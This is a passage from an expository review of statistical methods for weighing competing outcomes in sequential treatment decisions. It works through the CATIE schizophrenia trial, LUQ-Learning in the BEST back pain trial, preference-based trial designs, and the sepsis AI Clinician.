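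Another advantage is that investigators can set the scores before they see any results, so that nobody can choose numbers that favor a particular treatment. Here, however, Thall obtained the scores after the first results were in print, from the doctor who had run the trial. There is no sign that this biased the scores, and two simpler scoring systems also put CVD followed by TEE last and policies starting with TEC first. Setting the scores earlier would have been difficult, because the team learned which outcomes it needed to score only by finding out why men had stopped treatment, but a new trial could start from Millikan's list.

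The more serious weakness is that the scores reflect one doctor's values instead of those of the 150 patients. Other oncologists might not have shared those values. Thall recounts a letter in which Armstrong and colleagues called the trial's approach "aggressive and toxic" and objected to its use of PSA and its lack of a comparison with docetaxel, a drug that had lengthened survival in another trial. The team replied that its patients had lived longer than a statistical model predicted they would have on docetaxel, but did not correct for other differences between the trials. Longer survival would not settle the objection about toxicity. Wang and colleagues called the numbers a "scoring function" because, Thall explains, they wanted to avoid the controversial connotations of "utility". The numbers are still a utility, and calling them one would have made it more obvious that somebody had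 to choose them.

Patients could choose the seven scores themselves without another trial. The dataset now includes the response and toxicity for each course, so statisticians could rerun the analysis with each patient's scores. The results would be uncertain because so few men followed each policy, but they would show whether a man who dreads toxicity should start with something other than TEC. The schizophrenia case describes a method that runs the analysis for every possible weighting at once.

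## Schizophrenia: finding the best treatment for every weighting of the outcomes

If a patient disagreed with Millikan's scores for the prostate cancer trial, statisticians would have to rerun the analysis. The computer scientist Daniel Lizotte and colleagues developed methods that leave the trade-off open until a patient and doctor are ready to make it. They tested the methods on CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), a US trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Olanzapine, one of the most effective drugs in the trial, also caused the most weight gain.

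### The CATIE trial

Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia*, reported the first phase. Between 2001 and 2004, investigators at 57 sites randomized 1,493 patients to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone, ziprasidone or the older drug perphenazine for up to 18 months. Overall, 74% of patients stopped their drug early, ranging from 64% on olanzapine to 82% on quetiapine. Those who stopped could enter a second phase and be randomized again, as in a SMART.

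The main outcome was the time until a patient stopped the drug for any reason. The investigators chose it because it combines patients' and doctors' judgments of benefits and side effects. This gives patients some influence over the endpoint, but it doesn't show how they would trade one outcome against another. A patient who stops because of hallucinations counts the same as one who stops because of weight gain.

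In Phase 2, patients and their doctors chose between two arms. The efficacy arm, intended for patients whose first drug had not worked, compared clozapine with three other drugs. Clozapine is highly effective but can have severe side effects, and only 99 patients entered this arm. The other arm, intended for patients who could not tolerate their first drug, had 444. According to *Effectiveness of Olanzapine, Quetiapine, Risperidone, and Ziprasidone in Patients With Chronic Schizophrenia* (2006), 184 patients in this "tolerability" arm had actually stopped their first drug because it did not work, and 168 because of side effects. The results in this arm were as follows:

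| Drug | Median time on drug | Symptom score compared with olanzapine | Average weight change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 6.3 months | – | +1.3 lb |
| Risperidone | 7.0 months | No significant difference | Negligible |
| Quetiapine | 4.0 months | 6.8 points worse | Negligible |
| Ziprasidone | 2.8 months | 5.9 points worse | −1.7 lb |

The symptom scale runs from 30 to 210. A policy rewarded only for symptom relief would tend to choose olanzapine, and one rewarded only for weight control would choose ziprasidone.

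### Q-learning for every weight

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, put symptoms and body mass index on percentile scales from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. They combined the two with a preference weight $w$ on body weight:

$$U=(1-w)\times\text{symptom score}+w\times\text{weight score}$$

One of their illustrations, relabeled here and multiplied by 100, includes a treatment A that scores 80 on symptoms and 20 on weight, and a treatment B that scores 50 and 60. The two are equally good when

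$$80(1-w)+20w=50(1-w)+60w,$$

which gives $w=30/70$, or about 0.43. Below that weight A is better, and above it B is. Choosing B means giving up 30 symptom points for 40 weight points, so B suits anyone who would give up at least 0.75 of a symptom point for each weight point. A treatment that scored 20 and 70 would overtake B at a weight of 0.75. One that scored 30 and 40 would never be best, because B beats it on both outcomes.

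For the last stage of treatment, a program can find these thresholds directly, because each treatment's value is a straight line in $w$. The value of the best treatment, $V_2$, is the highest of these lines at each $w$, so it bends at each threshold. Thresholds differ between patients, so with 300 patients and four treatments there could be 900. The program runs the stage 1 regression at each threshold and can interpolate exactly between neighboring ones, because everything between them is linear. Trying a few evenly spaced weights would be simpler but could miss a policy. In the earlier two-drug example, a search in steps of 0.1 would miss drug A followed by maintenance, which is best only for weights between 0.714 and 0.741.

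The usual procedure is to measure a patient's preferences and then recommend a treatment. *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) instead identifies which preferences are consistent with each treatment. A patient can then see whether a small change in their preferences would change the recommended drug.

At the start of CATIE, olanzapine was best for patients who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone for those who cared only about body weight. Perphenazine and quetiapine were not best under any weighting of the outcomes. In the efficacy arm, clozapine was best except for patients with a strong preference for controlling their weight. This fits the direct results in MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?*: patients stayed on clozapine for a median of 10.5 months, compared with about 3 months on each of the other drugs.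 In the tolerability arm, the best drug changed from olanzapine to risperidone to ziprasidone as the weighting of body mass index rose, although for patients with lower symptom scores, risperidone was already best when that weighting was zero.

Lizotte and colleagues then added quality of life as a third outcome. In the tolerability arm, once the weight on body mass index was fixed, the recommended drug usually did not depend on how a patient divided the remaining weight between symptoms and quality of life, so a doctor could often skip asking about that division. But at the start of the trial, with the third outcome included, they could no longer rule out perphenazine or quetiapine for every patient.

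The meaning of a preference weight, such as 0.5, depends on the scales used to score the outcomes. Doubling every body-weight score would have lowered the threshold between A and B from 0.43 to 0.27, even though the treatments, their order and what patients wanted would have stayed the same. Stating the trade-off as an exchange rate, such as symptom points per body-weight point, avoids much of this confusion. A more serious limitation is that the analysis gave no margins of error and did not correct for missing data, so the thresholds look more precise than they are.

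### Recommending a set of treatments

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, ask for something that may be easier to state than an exchange rate. How large would an improvement in one outcome have to be, with everything else equal, for a doctor to change a patient's treatment? They call this a clinically significant difference. Write $\Delta_Y$ for the answer on symptoms and $\Delta_Z$ for the answer on weight. Let $r_Y$ and $r_Z$ be how much better treatment A is than treatment B on each outcome, on average, for patients with a given history. The rule recommends A alone if

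$$r_Y\ge\Delta_Y \text{ and } r_Z>-\Delta_Z,\quad\text{or}\quad r_Z\ge\Delta_Z \text{ and } r_Y>-\Delta_Y.$$

The rule returns only treatment A if A is significantly better than B on one outcome and not significantly worse on the other. The same test applies to B. If neither treatment passes, the rule returns both. It does not put either outcome first, unlike the method for ranked outcomes in the EXCEL case.

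For the tolerability arm, Laber and colleagues used data on 295 patients to compare olanzapine with the other three drugs combined. They set both thresholds at 5 percentile points. For a patient with median symptoms and weight, their regressions estimated that olanzapine was 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8.0 points worse on weight. The two outcomes favored different options for every patient history in the data, so the rule always returned both.

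That result depends on the thresholds. For the same median patient, other values would give different answers:

| Both thresholds | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Both options | Olanzapine is significantly better on symptoms and significantly worse on weight |
| 7 points | One of the other drugs | Only the difference in weight is significant |
| 10 points | Both options | Neither difference is significant |

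As with ranked outcomes, the thresholds act partly like preference weights. The table also shows that the rule can return both treatments either because the choice matters a great deal, as at 5 points, or because it hardly matters, as at 10. A doctor needs to know which reason applies.

The rule also treats the estimates as exact, though they could be off by chance. The 95% confidence interval for olanzapine's 6.5-point advantage on symptoms runs from about 0 to 13.

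The rule narrowed the choice more in the efficacy arm, where it recommended clozapine alone for most patients. It returned both options for roughly the thinnest quarter because it predicted that clozapine would significantly worsen their weight score. The support for this exception is weak, since the analysis had only 56 patients and the variation in clozapine's effect on weight with body mass index was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

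When the rule returns two treatments for Phase 2, nobody knows in advance which one a doctor will choose. This complicates the choice in Phase 1, since Q-learning normally assumes a single best next step. Laber and colleagues listed 61,659 rules that doctors might follow in Phase 2 while staying within the recommended sets. They kept a Phase 1 treatment if it was a reasonable choice under at least one of those rules.

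### More treatments and more stages

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, extended the approach to any number of treatments and stages. A multi-objective Markov decision process is a model of sequential decisions that keeps the outcomes separate instead of adding them into one reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ for a patient with starting history $h_1$ is then a list, or vector, of expected outcomes:

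$$\mathbf{V}(h_1,\pi)=\big(E[\text{symptom score}],\;E[\text{weight score}]\big)$$

A doctor could see these numbers for each drug and discuss them with the patient. The patient could also change priorities between stages, for example after gaining 20 pounds on the first drug. The 2012 method assumed that the weighting of the outcomes stayed the same throughout.

Keeping the outcomes separate also prevents moderate treatments from being discarded. Suppose three treatments score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4.9, 4.9). The balanced treatment is not best under any preference weight. Even with equal weights, it scores 4.9 and the others score 5. But many patients would prefer it to either extreme. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that randomized policies can reach combinations of average outcomes that no fixed policy can. Tossing a coin between the extremes would give an average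 of (5, 5), which is better than the balanced treatment on both outcomes, but each patient would still get one extreme or the other.

Lizotte and Laber first tried to exclude any treatment that was significantly worse than another on one outcome and not significantly better on any. With more than two treatments, this rule can behave oddly, because adding a treatment can exclude one that was acceptable before. Suppose three treatments score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6) on two outcomes, and the threshold for a significant difference is 0.5. If only the first and last are available, the rule keeps both, because the last is 0.7 better on the second outcome. Adding the middle treatment excludes the last one, even though the first treatment excludes the middle one.

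They therefore adopted a stricter test, which excludes a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than the threshold on at least one. Treatments that fail only the original test are kept, with a warning that they sacrifice a lot on one outcome for a small gain on another.

The program again has to account for future choices, and there are far too many to check one by one. In the tolerability arm alone, more than $10^{124}$ ways of assigning treatments to the observed patients were consistent with the recommended sets. Only 1,213 of them followed a rule that the regression model could represent, so the program considered only those. The program can then keep a first drug if that drug is a reasonable choice under at least one future policy (the lenient version) or only if it is reasonable under all of them (the strict version).

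The choice of rule made a large difference to how many of the five drugs remained in Phase 1:

| Rule | Average number of drugs kept | Patient histories with at least one drug excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed preference weight | 2.26 | 100% |
| Not beaten on both outcomes, lenient | 4.14 | 68% |
| With 2.5-point thresholds, lenient, without drugs that carry a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
| With 2.5-point thresholds, strict | 2.56 | 100% |

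Lizotte and Laber argue that, of two acceptable rules, the one that leaves more choice is preferable. The amount of choice can't be the only standard, because a rule that always returned all five drugs would leave the most.

### Setting a limit on harm

Doctors often think in terms of limits: the best symptom control that doesn't cause too much weight gain. A constrained policy makes this formal by maximizing one outcome while keeping another within a limit $c$:

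$$\max_\pi E[\text{symptom relief}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\text{weight gain}]\le c$$

Linn, Laber and Stefanski (2016) developed this approach for SMARTs in *Estimation of dynamic treatment regimes for complex outcomes*. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) describes it as one of surprisingly few methods that focus on adverse events, and cautions that randomized trials are usually too small for tailoring treatment to many kinds of patient.

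Duke and colleagues object that choosing the limit amounts to choosing a composite outcome, so the choice isn't purely medical. In an invented example, a strong drug makes every patient gain 6 pounds more than a mild one does. It improves symptoms by an extra 12 points in one third of patients, 6 points in another third and 3 points in the rest. If the average extra weight gain can't exceed 2 pounds, only the patients whose symptoms improve by the extra 12 points get the strong drug. This limit implies that an extra pound is worth accepting for 2 points of improvement but not for 1. Raising the limit to 4 pounds implies that 1 point is enough.

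Because the limit applies to the average, it also doesn't account for individual preferences. With a 2-pound limit, a patient who would gain 6 points of symptom relief and doesn't mind the extra weight still gets the mild drug.

*Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) offers two versions of its method, one that limits risk across the population and one that uses a combined utility. The method replaces the average outcome with a chosen quantile, such as the level that all but the worst-off quarter of patients reach. In data on depression and sepsis, it balanced benefits and risks better than earlier quantile methods. Researchers still have to choose the quantile and either the limit or the utility.

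### When the set rules nothing out

The main objection to set-valued policies is that they may give doctors little help in choosing a treatment. In the tolerability arm, a doctor who consulted the rule would learn only that both olanzapine and the alternatives were reasonable.

A simulation by Laber and colleagues partly supports this objection. They imagined a doctor who picks the better treatment for each patient 75% of the time. When 80% of patients had one clearly best treatment, the rule screened out so many bad choices that even a doctor who always picked the worst remaining treatment did better than the first doctor did without the rule. When only 10% had a clearly best treatment, the rule made little difference.

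The reply is that the conflict is real, and a method that gives a single answer has to settle it for the patient. In the same simulation, when outcomes conflicted for 45% or 80% of patients, a formula with a slightly wrong preference weight could do almost as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the set. When conflicts were rare, the formula did well unless its weight was badly wrong.

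The reply is convincing only if the patient also sees how large the conflict is. A patient can think about a difference of 6 points on the symptom scale and 3 pounds a month, as between olanzapine and ziprasidone, but "either drug is reasonable" is not much use. The patient should also hear about side effects that the analysis left out. In the tolerability arm, 29% of patients on risperidone had sexual side effects, compared with 11 to 17% on the other drugs.

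The methods also work well together, because the set-valued rule finds the conflict and the preference-weight calculation shows what would resolve it. With Laber and colleagues' estimates for the median patient, olanzapine is the better choice if $w$ is below 6.5/(6.5 + 8.0), or 0.45, meaning that the patient would give up no more than about 0.8 of a symptom point for each weight point. But the uncertainty about symptoms alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0 to about 0.62, so the trial can't settle the choice for patients whose $w$ is in that range. Patients with a higher $w$ can avoid olanzapine with more confidence, provided that they know their $w$. Researchers tried to estimate such preference weights in the chronic low back pain case.

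## Chronic low back pain: estimating each patient's own priorities

A cutoff such as 0.45 on the weight for body mass index helps only patients who know how much weight they give that outcome, and few people think of their priorities as numbers. Statisticians, most of them at the University of North Carolina, have developed a method that estimates the weights from answers to ordinary questionnaires. They designed it around a trial in chronic low back pain, where one patient may mainly want the pain to stop while another wants to get back to gardening even if it hurts.

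### The BEST trial

Chronic low back pain, meaning pain on most days for at least three months, affects 10 to 20% of US adults. Several treatments work, but the average improvement is modest because some patients get much better and others don't improve at all. *The Back Pain Consortium (BACPAC) Research Program*, an overview of that program, noted that doctors had no algorithm for choosing among treatments based on a patient's characteristics. The program's Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST) trial, a two-stage SMART at 12 US sites, was designed to provide one.

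Sperger, Kidwell and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST)*, list four treatments: enhanced self-care, acceptance and commitment therapy (a psychological therapy), the antidepressant duloxetine, and exercise with manual therapy. There was no placebo group, because each treatment had already done better than placebo in earlier studies. Patients started on a random one of the four. After 12 weeks, they rated their overall change from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) and completed the PEG, a 0 to 10 pain scale on which lower is better. These two answers determined the next 12 weeks:

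| Overall change | PEG score | Second treatment period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Below 4 | Same treatment |
| 1–2 | 4 or higher | Same treatment plus a random second one |
| 3–4 | Any | Randomized to add a treatment or switch |
| 5–7 | Any | Switch to a random new treatment |

Patients who began with self-care could add a treatment but not switch, since nobody can unlearn the skills it teaches.

The trial's endpoint is the PEG (pain, enjoyment of life and general activity) score at 24 weeks, which averages each patient's ratings of how bad the pain is, how much it interferes with enjoyment of life, and how much it interferes with general activity. Patients supply all three ratings, so the endpoint avoids the main problem with surrogates. But it still fixes the trade-off between the three by weighting them equally for every patient, so a two-point improvement in pain always counts the same as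 a two-point improvement in activity.

Sperger and colleagues wanted 630 patients to complete the trial. In their simulations, a trial of that size had an 81% chance of finding a policy at least 90% as good as the best possible one. The simulations used the PEG as the single outcome, as does the planned primary analysis, so they don't show whether 630 patients are also enough to tailor treatment to personal priorities. The paper, from March 2025, sets out the planned analysis and gives no results.

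### From answers to weights

To learn what patients wanted, the investigators also asked them three kinds of question, described in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023). At the start and again after 12 weeks, patients made 12 choices between pairs of scenarios and ranked the three outcomes by importance. At the end of each treatment period, they rated their satisfaction with the latest treatment from 1 to 7.

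Latent Utility Q-Learning, or LUQ-Learning, treats each patient's preference weights as hidden ("latent") and the answers as evidence about them. Let $\mathbf{Y}$ be the list of a patient's outcomes, each scored so that higher is better, and $\mathbf{E}$ the list of that patient's weights, which add up to 1. The utility is

$$U=\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{Y}=E_1Y_1+E_2Y_2+\dots$$

The calculation at the last stage goes as follows:

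1. Specify how likely a person with given weights is to give each answer. Someone who puts most weight on pain will usually choose the scenario with less pain, but not always.
2. Start from an assumed spread of weights in the population and update it with the patient's answers, using Bayes' rule. The average of the updated distribution is the patient's expected weights, $\bar{\mathbf{E}}(h_2)$.
3. Predict each outcome under each treatment by regression. This gives the expected outcomes, $\bar{\mathbf{Y}}(h_2,a_2)$.
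4. Multiply each expected weight by the matching expected outcome and add up the results:

$$Q_2(h_2,a_2)=\bar{\mathbf{E}}(h_2)\cdot\bar{\mathbf{Y}}(h_2,a_2)$$

The best second treatment is the one with the highest $Q_2$. That maximum becomes $V_2$, and the method then works back to the first stage exactly as in ordinary Q-learning.

Satisfaction ratings help reveal a patient's priorities because researchers also know how the patient was doing at the time. Suppose two patients have less pain but are no more active. If one is delighted and the other disappointed, the first probably puts more weight on pain. The method treats every answer as uncertain evidence, so it can also combine questionnaires that disagree somewhat, as different ways of asking did in the laryngeal cancer studies.

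### One patient, two outcomes

In an invented example with two outcomes, pain relief and activity, duloxetine has an expected score of 7 for pain relief and 4 for activity. Exercise has an expected score of 5 for pain relief and 5.5 for activity. Half of all patients put a weight of 0.8 on pain relief and 0.2 on activity, and the other half do the reverse. Before asking anything, a doctor would expect a new patient's weight on pain relief to be 0.5.

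The doctor asks the patient to choose between a month with less pain and a month with more activity. People choose the option that fits their main priority 80% of the time. The patient chooses activity, so the probability that activity is the main priority rises from 50% to 80%. The expected weight on pain relief is now 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

| Patient's answer | Expected weight on pain relief | Utility of duloxetine | Utility of exercise |
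|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Less pain | 0.68 | 6.04 | 5.16 |
| More activity | 0.32 | 4.96 | 5.34 |

With equal weights, as in the PEG, everyone would get duloxetine. One answer is enough to change the recommendation for this patient, but the new recommendation could easily be wrong. There is still a 20% chance that the patient mainly wants pain relief, in which case duloxetine would score 6.4 and exercise 5.1. If the patient gave the same answer to a second question, that chance would fall to about 6%.

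Zitovsky and colleagues offer two other ways to handle the remaining uncertainty. The modal policy chooses the treatment most likely to be best for the patient, and the robust policy chooses the one with the best result under the least favorable plausible weights. Suppose the patient's answers had left a 60% chance that activity comes first. The expected weight on pain relief would be 0.44, and duloxetine would score slightly higher than exercise, 5.32 to 5.28. The modal policy would choose exercise, which is better in the more likely case. The robust policy would also choose exercise, because it scores at least 5.1 with either set of weights, while duloxetine could score as low as 4.6. If the policies recommend different treatments for a patient, it is sensible to ask more questions before treating.

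All three policies assume that outcomes trade off at a constant rate. This assumption would misrepresent a patient who needs to be able to climb the stairs at home and places little value on pain relief until they can. Zitovsky and colleagues leave utilities in which the rate varies for future work.

### When priorities affect results

Step 4 multiplies two averages, which is not generally the same as averaging the product. For each outcome $j$, among patients with the same recorded history and treatment,

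$$\text{average of }E_jY_j=\bar E_j\,\bar Y_j+\operatorname{Cov}(E_j,Y_j).$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if patients who care more about an outcome also do better on it. LUQ-Learning sets it to zero by assuming sequential preference independence, which means that, given a patient's history, including the questionnaire answers, the hidden weights are independent of which treatment the patient receives and how well the patient would do on any treatment. This assumption makes the method much simpler because researchers can model the questionnaires and the outcomes separately.

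Randomization satisfies the part of the assumption about which treatment patients receive, but not the part about results. In back pain, the second part could fail because exercise works better for people who do it at home, and people who badly want to be active again are more likely to do so.

The same two treatments can be compared in patients whose questionnaires suggest that activity and pain relief are equally likely to be their main priority. When assigned exercise, patients who prioritize activity do it every day and score 7.5 on activity, while those who prioritize pain relief soon stop and score 3.5. Both groups score 5 on pain relief with exercise, and duloxetine works equally well in both.

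| | Utility of exercise | Utility of duloxetine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who mainly want activity | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Patients who mainly want pain relief | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| True average | 5.85 | 5.50 |
| LUQ-Learning's estimate | 5.25 | 5.50 |

The average activity score on exercise is still 5.5, so LUQ-Learning again estimates a utility of 5.25 and recommends duloxetine. Exercise is actually better on average by 0.35. The estimate doesn't account for the large gains in activity going to the people who value them most.

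BEST's data could well contain this pattern. Its main analysis includes anyone who attended at least one session of therapy or exercise in the first period, or took at least one duloxetine pill, so patients who made very different efforts will count as having had the same treatment. Better questionnaires would help, because the assumption concerns only priorities that the answers don't capture. Researchers could also add attendance during the first 12 weeks to the history used for the second decision. They can't do this for the first decision, because patients haven't started treatment yet.

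### What the simulations found

Zitovsky and colleagues tested LUQ-Learning on simulated patients modeled on BEST, not on the trial's data. Each simulated patient had three outcomes scored from 0 to 10. Treatment had no effect on the first, and whatever improved the second made the third worse. They ran 400 simulations at each of several sample sizes and compared four ways of learning a policy. The table shows how much each policy improved average utility compared with the trial's random assignment.

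| Policy | 300 patients | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the true weights | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| LUQ-Learning | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Q-learning with equal weights | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Q-learning on final satisfaction | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, close to BEST's target, LUQ-Learning beat ordinary Q-learning with equal weights by 0.006 points on a 10-point scale, a difference no patient would notice. The random error in each average was about as large, but the methods used the same simulated patients, so the comparison is more precise than that error suggests. Even knowing every patient's true weights would have improved on equal weights by only 0.019 points. In this simulation, difficulty predicting treatment effects limited the policies far more than not knowing what patients wanted.

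The satisfaction policy did badly in small samples, but with 4,800 patients it outperformed all the others, including the policy that used the true weights. The latter still had to estimate treatment effects, so its performance isn't a strict upper limit. The result undercuts the paper's general claim that LUQ-Learning outperforms the satisfaction approach, though few SMARTs will have 4,800 participants.

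In a second simulation with 600 patients, LUQ-Learning's lead over equal weights grew from 0.019 with two treatment decisions to 0.046 with eight. More decisions gave patients more opportunities to answer questions, which improved the estimates of their weights.

The investigators also tried assuming the wrong spread of weights in the population. At 600 patients, this made the error in the estimated weights about five times as large. Collecting more data hardly reduced the error, which was nearly as large with 4,800 patients as with 300. LUQ-Learning still did slightly better than equal weights, but it fell further behind the policy that used the true weights. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore recommend fitting several preference models and checking which one best predicts answers held back from the fitting.

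### Related methods

LUQ-Learning extends work by Butler and colleagues (2018), who estimated hidden weights from yes-or-no questions and used them to choose between two treatments at a single decision. Their method uses item response theory, which was borrowed from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Zitovsky and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation modeled on the first phase of the CATIE schizophrenia trial. With 200 patients, LUQ-Learning improved average utility by 3.27, Butler's method by 2.37, and a policy that used the true weights by 3.83. Some of LUQ-Learning's advantage may come from a final satisfaction rating that Zitovsky and colleagues added to Butler's design. Preferences matter much more in this simulation than in the BEST simulation, where using the true weights added little.

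In 2021, Zhong and colleagues extended Butler's approach to two stages with SAPP-Q-Learning, which weighs survival against quality of life. Survival data are harder to analyze because a study usually ends while some patients are still alive. Researchers then know only the minimum time those patients survived, and leaving them out would make survival look shorter than it is.

*Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) addresses the same difficulty for a single decision in cancer. The utility is quality-adjusted time, as in the two-drug example. Suppose a patient lives four months before the tumor shrinks and another ten before the cancer progresses. If the time after shrinkage has a weight of 1, the total is 10 months when the earlier period has a weight of 0, 12 when it has a weight of 0.5, and 14 when it has a weight of 1. To correct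 for incomplete follow-up, the method counts patients who are still under observation more heavily. If half the patients remain under observation at a given time, each of them counts twice. This assumes that loss to follow-up is unrelated to health. Researchers compute a rule for each of several preset combinations of weights rather than estimating each patient's weights, and a patient gets the rule whose weights are closest to their own priorities.

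All of these methods assume that a patient's weights stay the same during treatment. LUQ-Learning updates its estimate of the weights as answers come in, but the weights themselves do not move. In October, Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, dropped this assumption. Their utility at stage $j$ is

$$U_j=\Phi(H_j)\,F_j+\{1-\Phi(H_j)\}\,S_j,$$

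where $F_j$ is the treatment's efficacy and $S_j$ is a score for toxicity on which higher is better. $H_j$ is the patient's hidden preference at that stage, and the function $\Phi$ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. A preference of 0 means equal weights, and a preference of 1 means a weight of 0.84 on efficacy. The method adds up the utilities from all stages. It also accepts questions with more than two possible answers and produces a decision tree that a doctor can read.

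Zhong and Wang give the example of a college student with epilepsy. In the city, the student may accept a higher risk of seizures and not being able to drive in order to think clearly. After a move to the suburbs, being able to drive may matter more. Suppose that a strong drug scores 9 for seizure control and 4 for mental clarity, and a mild one scores 6 and 8. If the weight on seizure control is 0.3 at college and 0.8 after the move, with the remaining weight on mental clarity, the mild drug is better at college (7.4 against 5.5) and the strong one is better after the move (8.0 against 6.4). A method that used a constant weight of 0.55 on seizure control would recommend the mild drug both times.

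When a patient's weights can change, it is unclear whether their current or later priorities should count in an early decision with late effects. APP-RL evaluates each stage using the patient's weights at that stage. This seems right for the student, but a patient at college choosing a treatment with permanent side effects would have to guess what they will care about in ten years.

LUQ-Learning already combined patient preferences with several stages and more than two treatments, although Zhong and Wang write that they know of no earlier method that does. Their method adds changing weights. So far they have tested it only in simulations. It relies on the same kind of independence assumption as LUQ-Learning, so unrecorded priorities that affect adherence would bias its estimates too. They note that researchers can weaken this assumption by using more complicated models.

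### Preferring a treatment or preferring an outcome

A patient might care most about being able to walk the dog but ask for duloxetine because a neighbor recovered on it. This preference for a treatment combines what the patient wants with what the patient believes about the drug, and the belief may be wrong. If exercise does more for walking, giving the patient duloxetine honors the request at the expense of the goal. BEST's questionnaires are about outcomes, and the answers do not affect which treatment a patient gets during the trial.

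Other trials use patients' treatment preferences to assign treatment. In a partially randomized preference trial, people with a strong preference receive the treatment they want and everyone else is randomized. PRPP-SMART (Wank and colleagues, 2024) extends this design to trials with several stages. Such trials can recruit people who would refuse randomization. However, Wang, Deliu and colleagues (2022) caution in *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* that the randomized comparison covers only people with mild preferences, who may respond differently from those with strong ones.

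STAR\*D, a large US depression trial, combined patient choice with randomization. At its second and third stages, patients could choose between switching treatments and adding one, and the investigators then randomized them among the options in the category they chose. This allows a fair comparison of one switch with another, but not of switching with adding, because different kinds of patients may have chosen each.

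Wang, Deliu and colleagues propose a design called SMART-EXAM, which randomizes patients with equal odds in the first stage and individual odds in the second. Before the second stage, patients whose first treatment has not worked say which option they prefer, and researchers predict how much each would benefit from it. An imaginary market then sets each person's odds, given a fixed number of places on each treatment. Suppose 100 such patients are to fill 50 places on treatment A and 50 on treatment B, and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B. Equal randomization gives about 50 patients their choice. The most that any allocation could satisfy is 80, because A has room for only 50 of the 70 who want it, and the market can move the result toward that limit.

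Because researchers know the odds, they can correct for them by reweighting, as in the prostate cancer trial. However, very uneven odds make the results less precise. In simulations, SMART-EXAM improved participants' welfare and could still identify a good policy, provided the investigators chose its settings well.

The design defines a participant's utility as the probability of receiving the treatment they prefer. That probability is a reasonable measure of how fairly a trial treats its participants, and raising it may reduce dropout. But it doesn't measure how participants would trade pain against activity, so it couldn't replace $\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{Y}$ in learning a policy for future patients.

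Questionnaires can also mix up the two kinds of preference. The CATIE simulation estimates how patients weigh symptoms against side effects from ten questions in the Drug Attitude Inventory, which asks how people feel about taking medication. Someone may dislike taking a pill every day because it reminds them of being ill, even if it causes no side effects. The model would count that answer as a high weight on avoiding side effects and might recommend a weaker drug, which the patient would still have to take every day.

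## Sepsis and the AI Clinician: survival as the only reward

Many patients with severe sepsis are sedated or confused, and doctors must choose doses within hours, so they can rarely question patients as researchers did in the back pain trial. Survival is the obvious goal to use instead. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) made survival the only goal of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Fluids refill the circulation, and vasopressors raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors vary widely in how they balance the two.

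### How the system works

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The investigators took up to 72 hours of records from around the start of each patient's sepsis and divided them into 4-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory values and the treatments given. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar records, which served as the states. The 25 possible treatments combined one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors.

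The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The program used the records to estimate how likely each treatment was to move a patient from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. It then found the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state.

The investigators built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients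 whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

These scores imply a death rate. If a fraction $m$ of patients die, the average reward before discounting is

$$100(1-m)-100m=100-200m.$$

A score of 84.5 means that at most 7.75% of patients would die, and discounting lowers the implied figure further. The actual hospital death rate was 16.4%. Halving deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be an extraordinary result, especially as Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed. They made their estimate by reweighting patient records, which can make the result depend on very few patients, so part of the gain is probably an artifact of the evaluation.

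### The case for survival

Survival is easy to establish, so using it as the reward avoids disputes like the one over heart attacks in EXCEL. It is also hard to game, unlike blood pressure, which a policy can raise without helping the patient. Almost everyone who accepts intensive care also wants to survive it.

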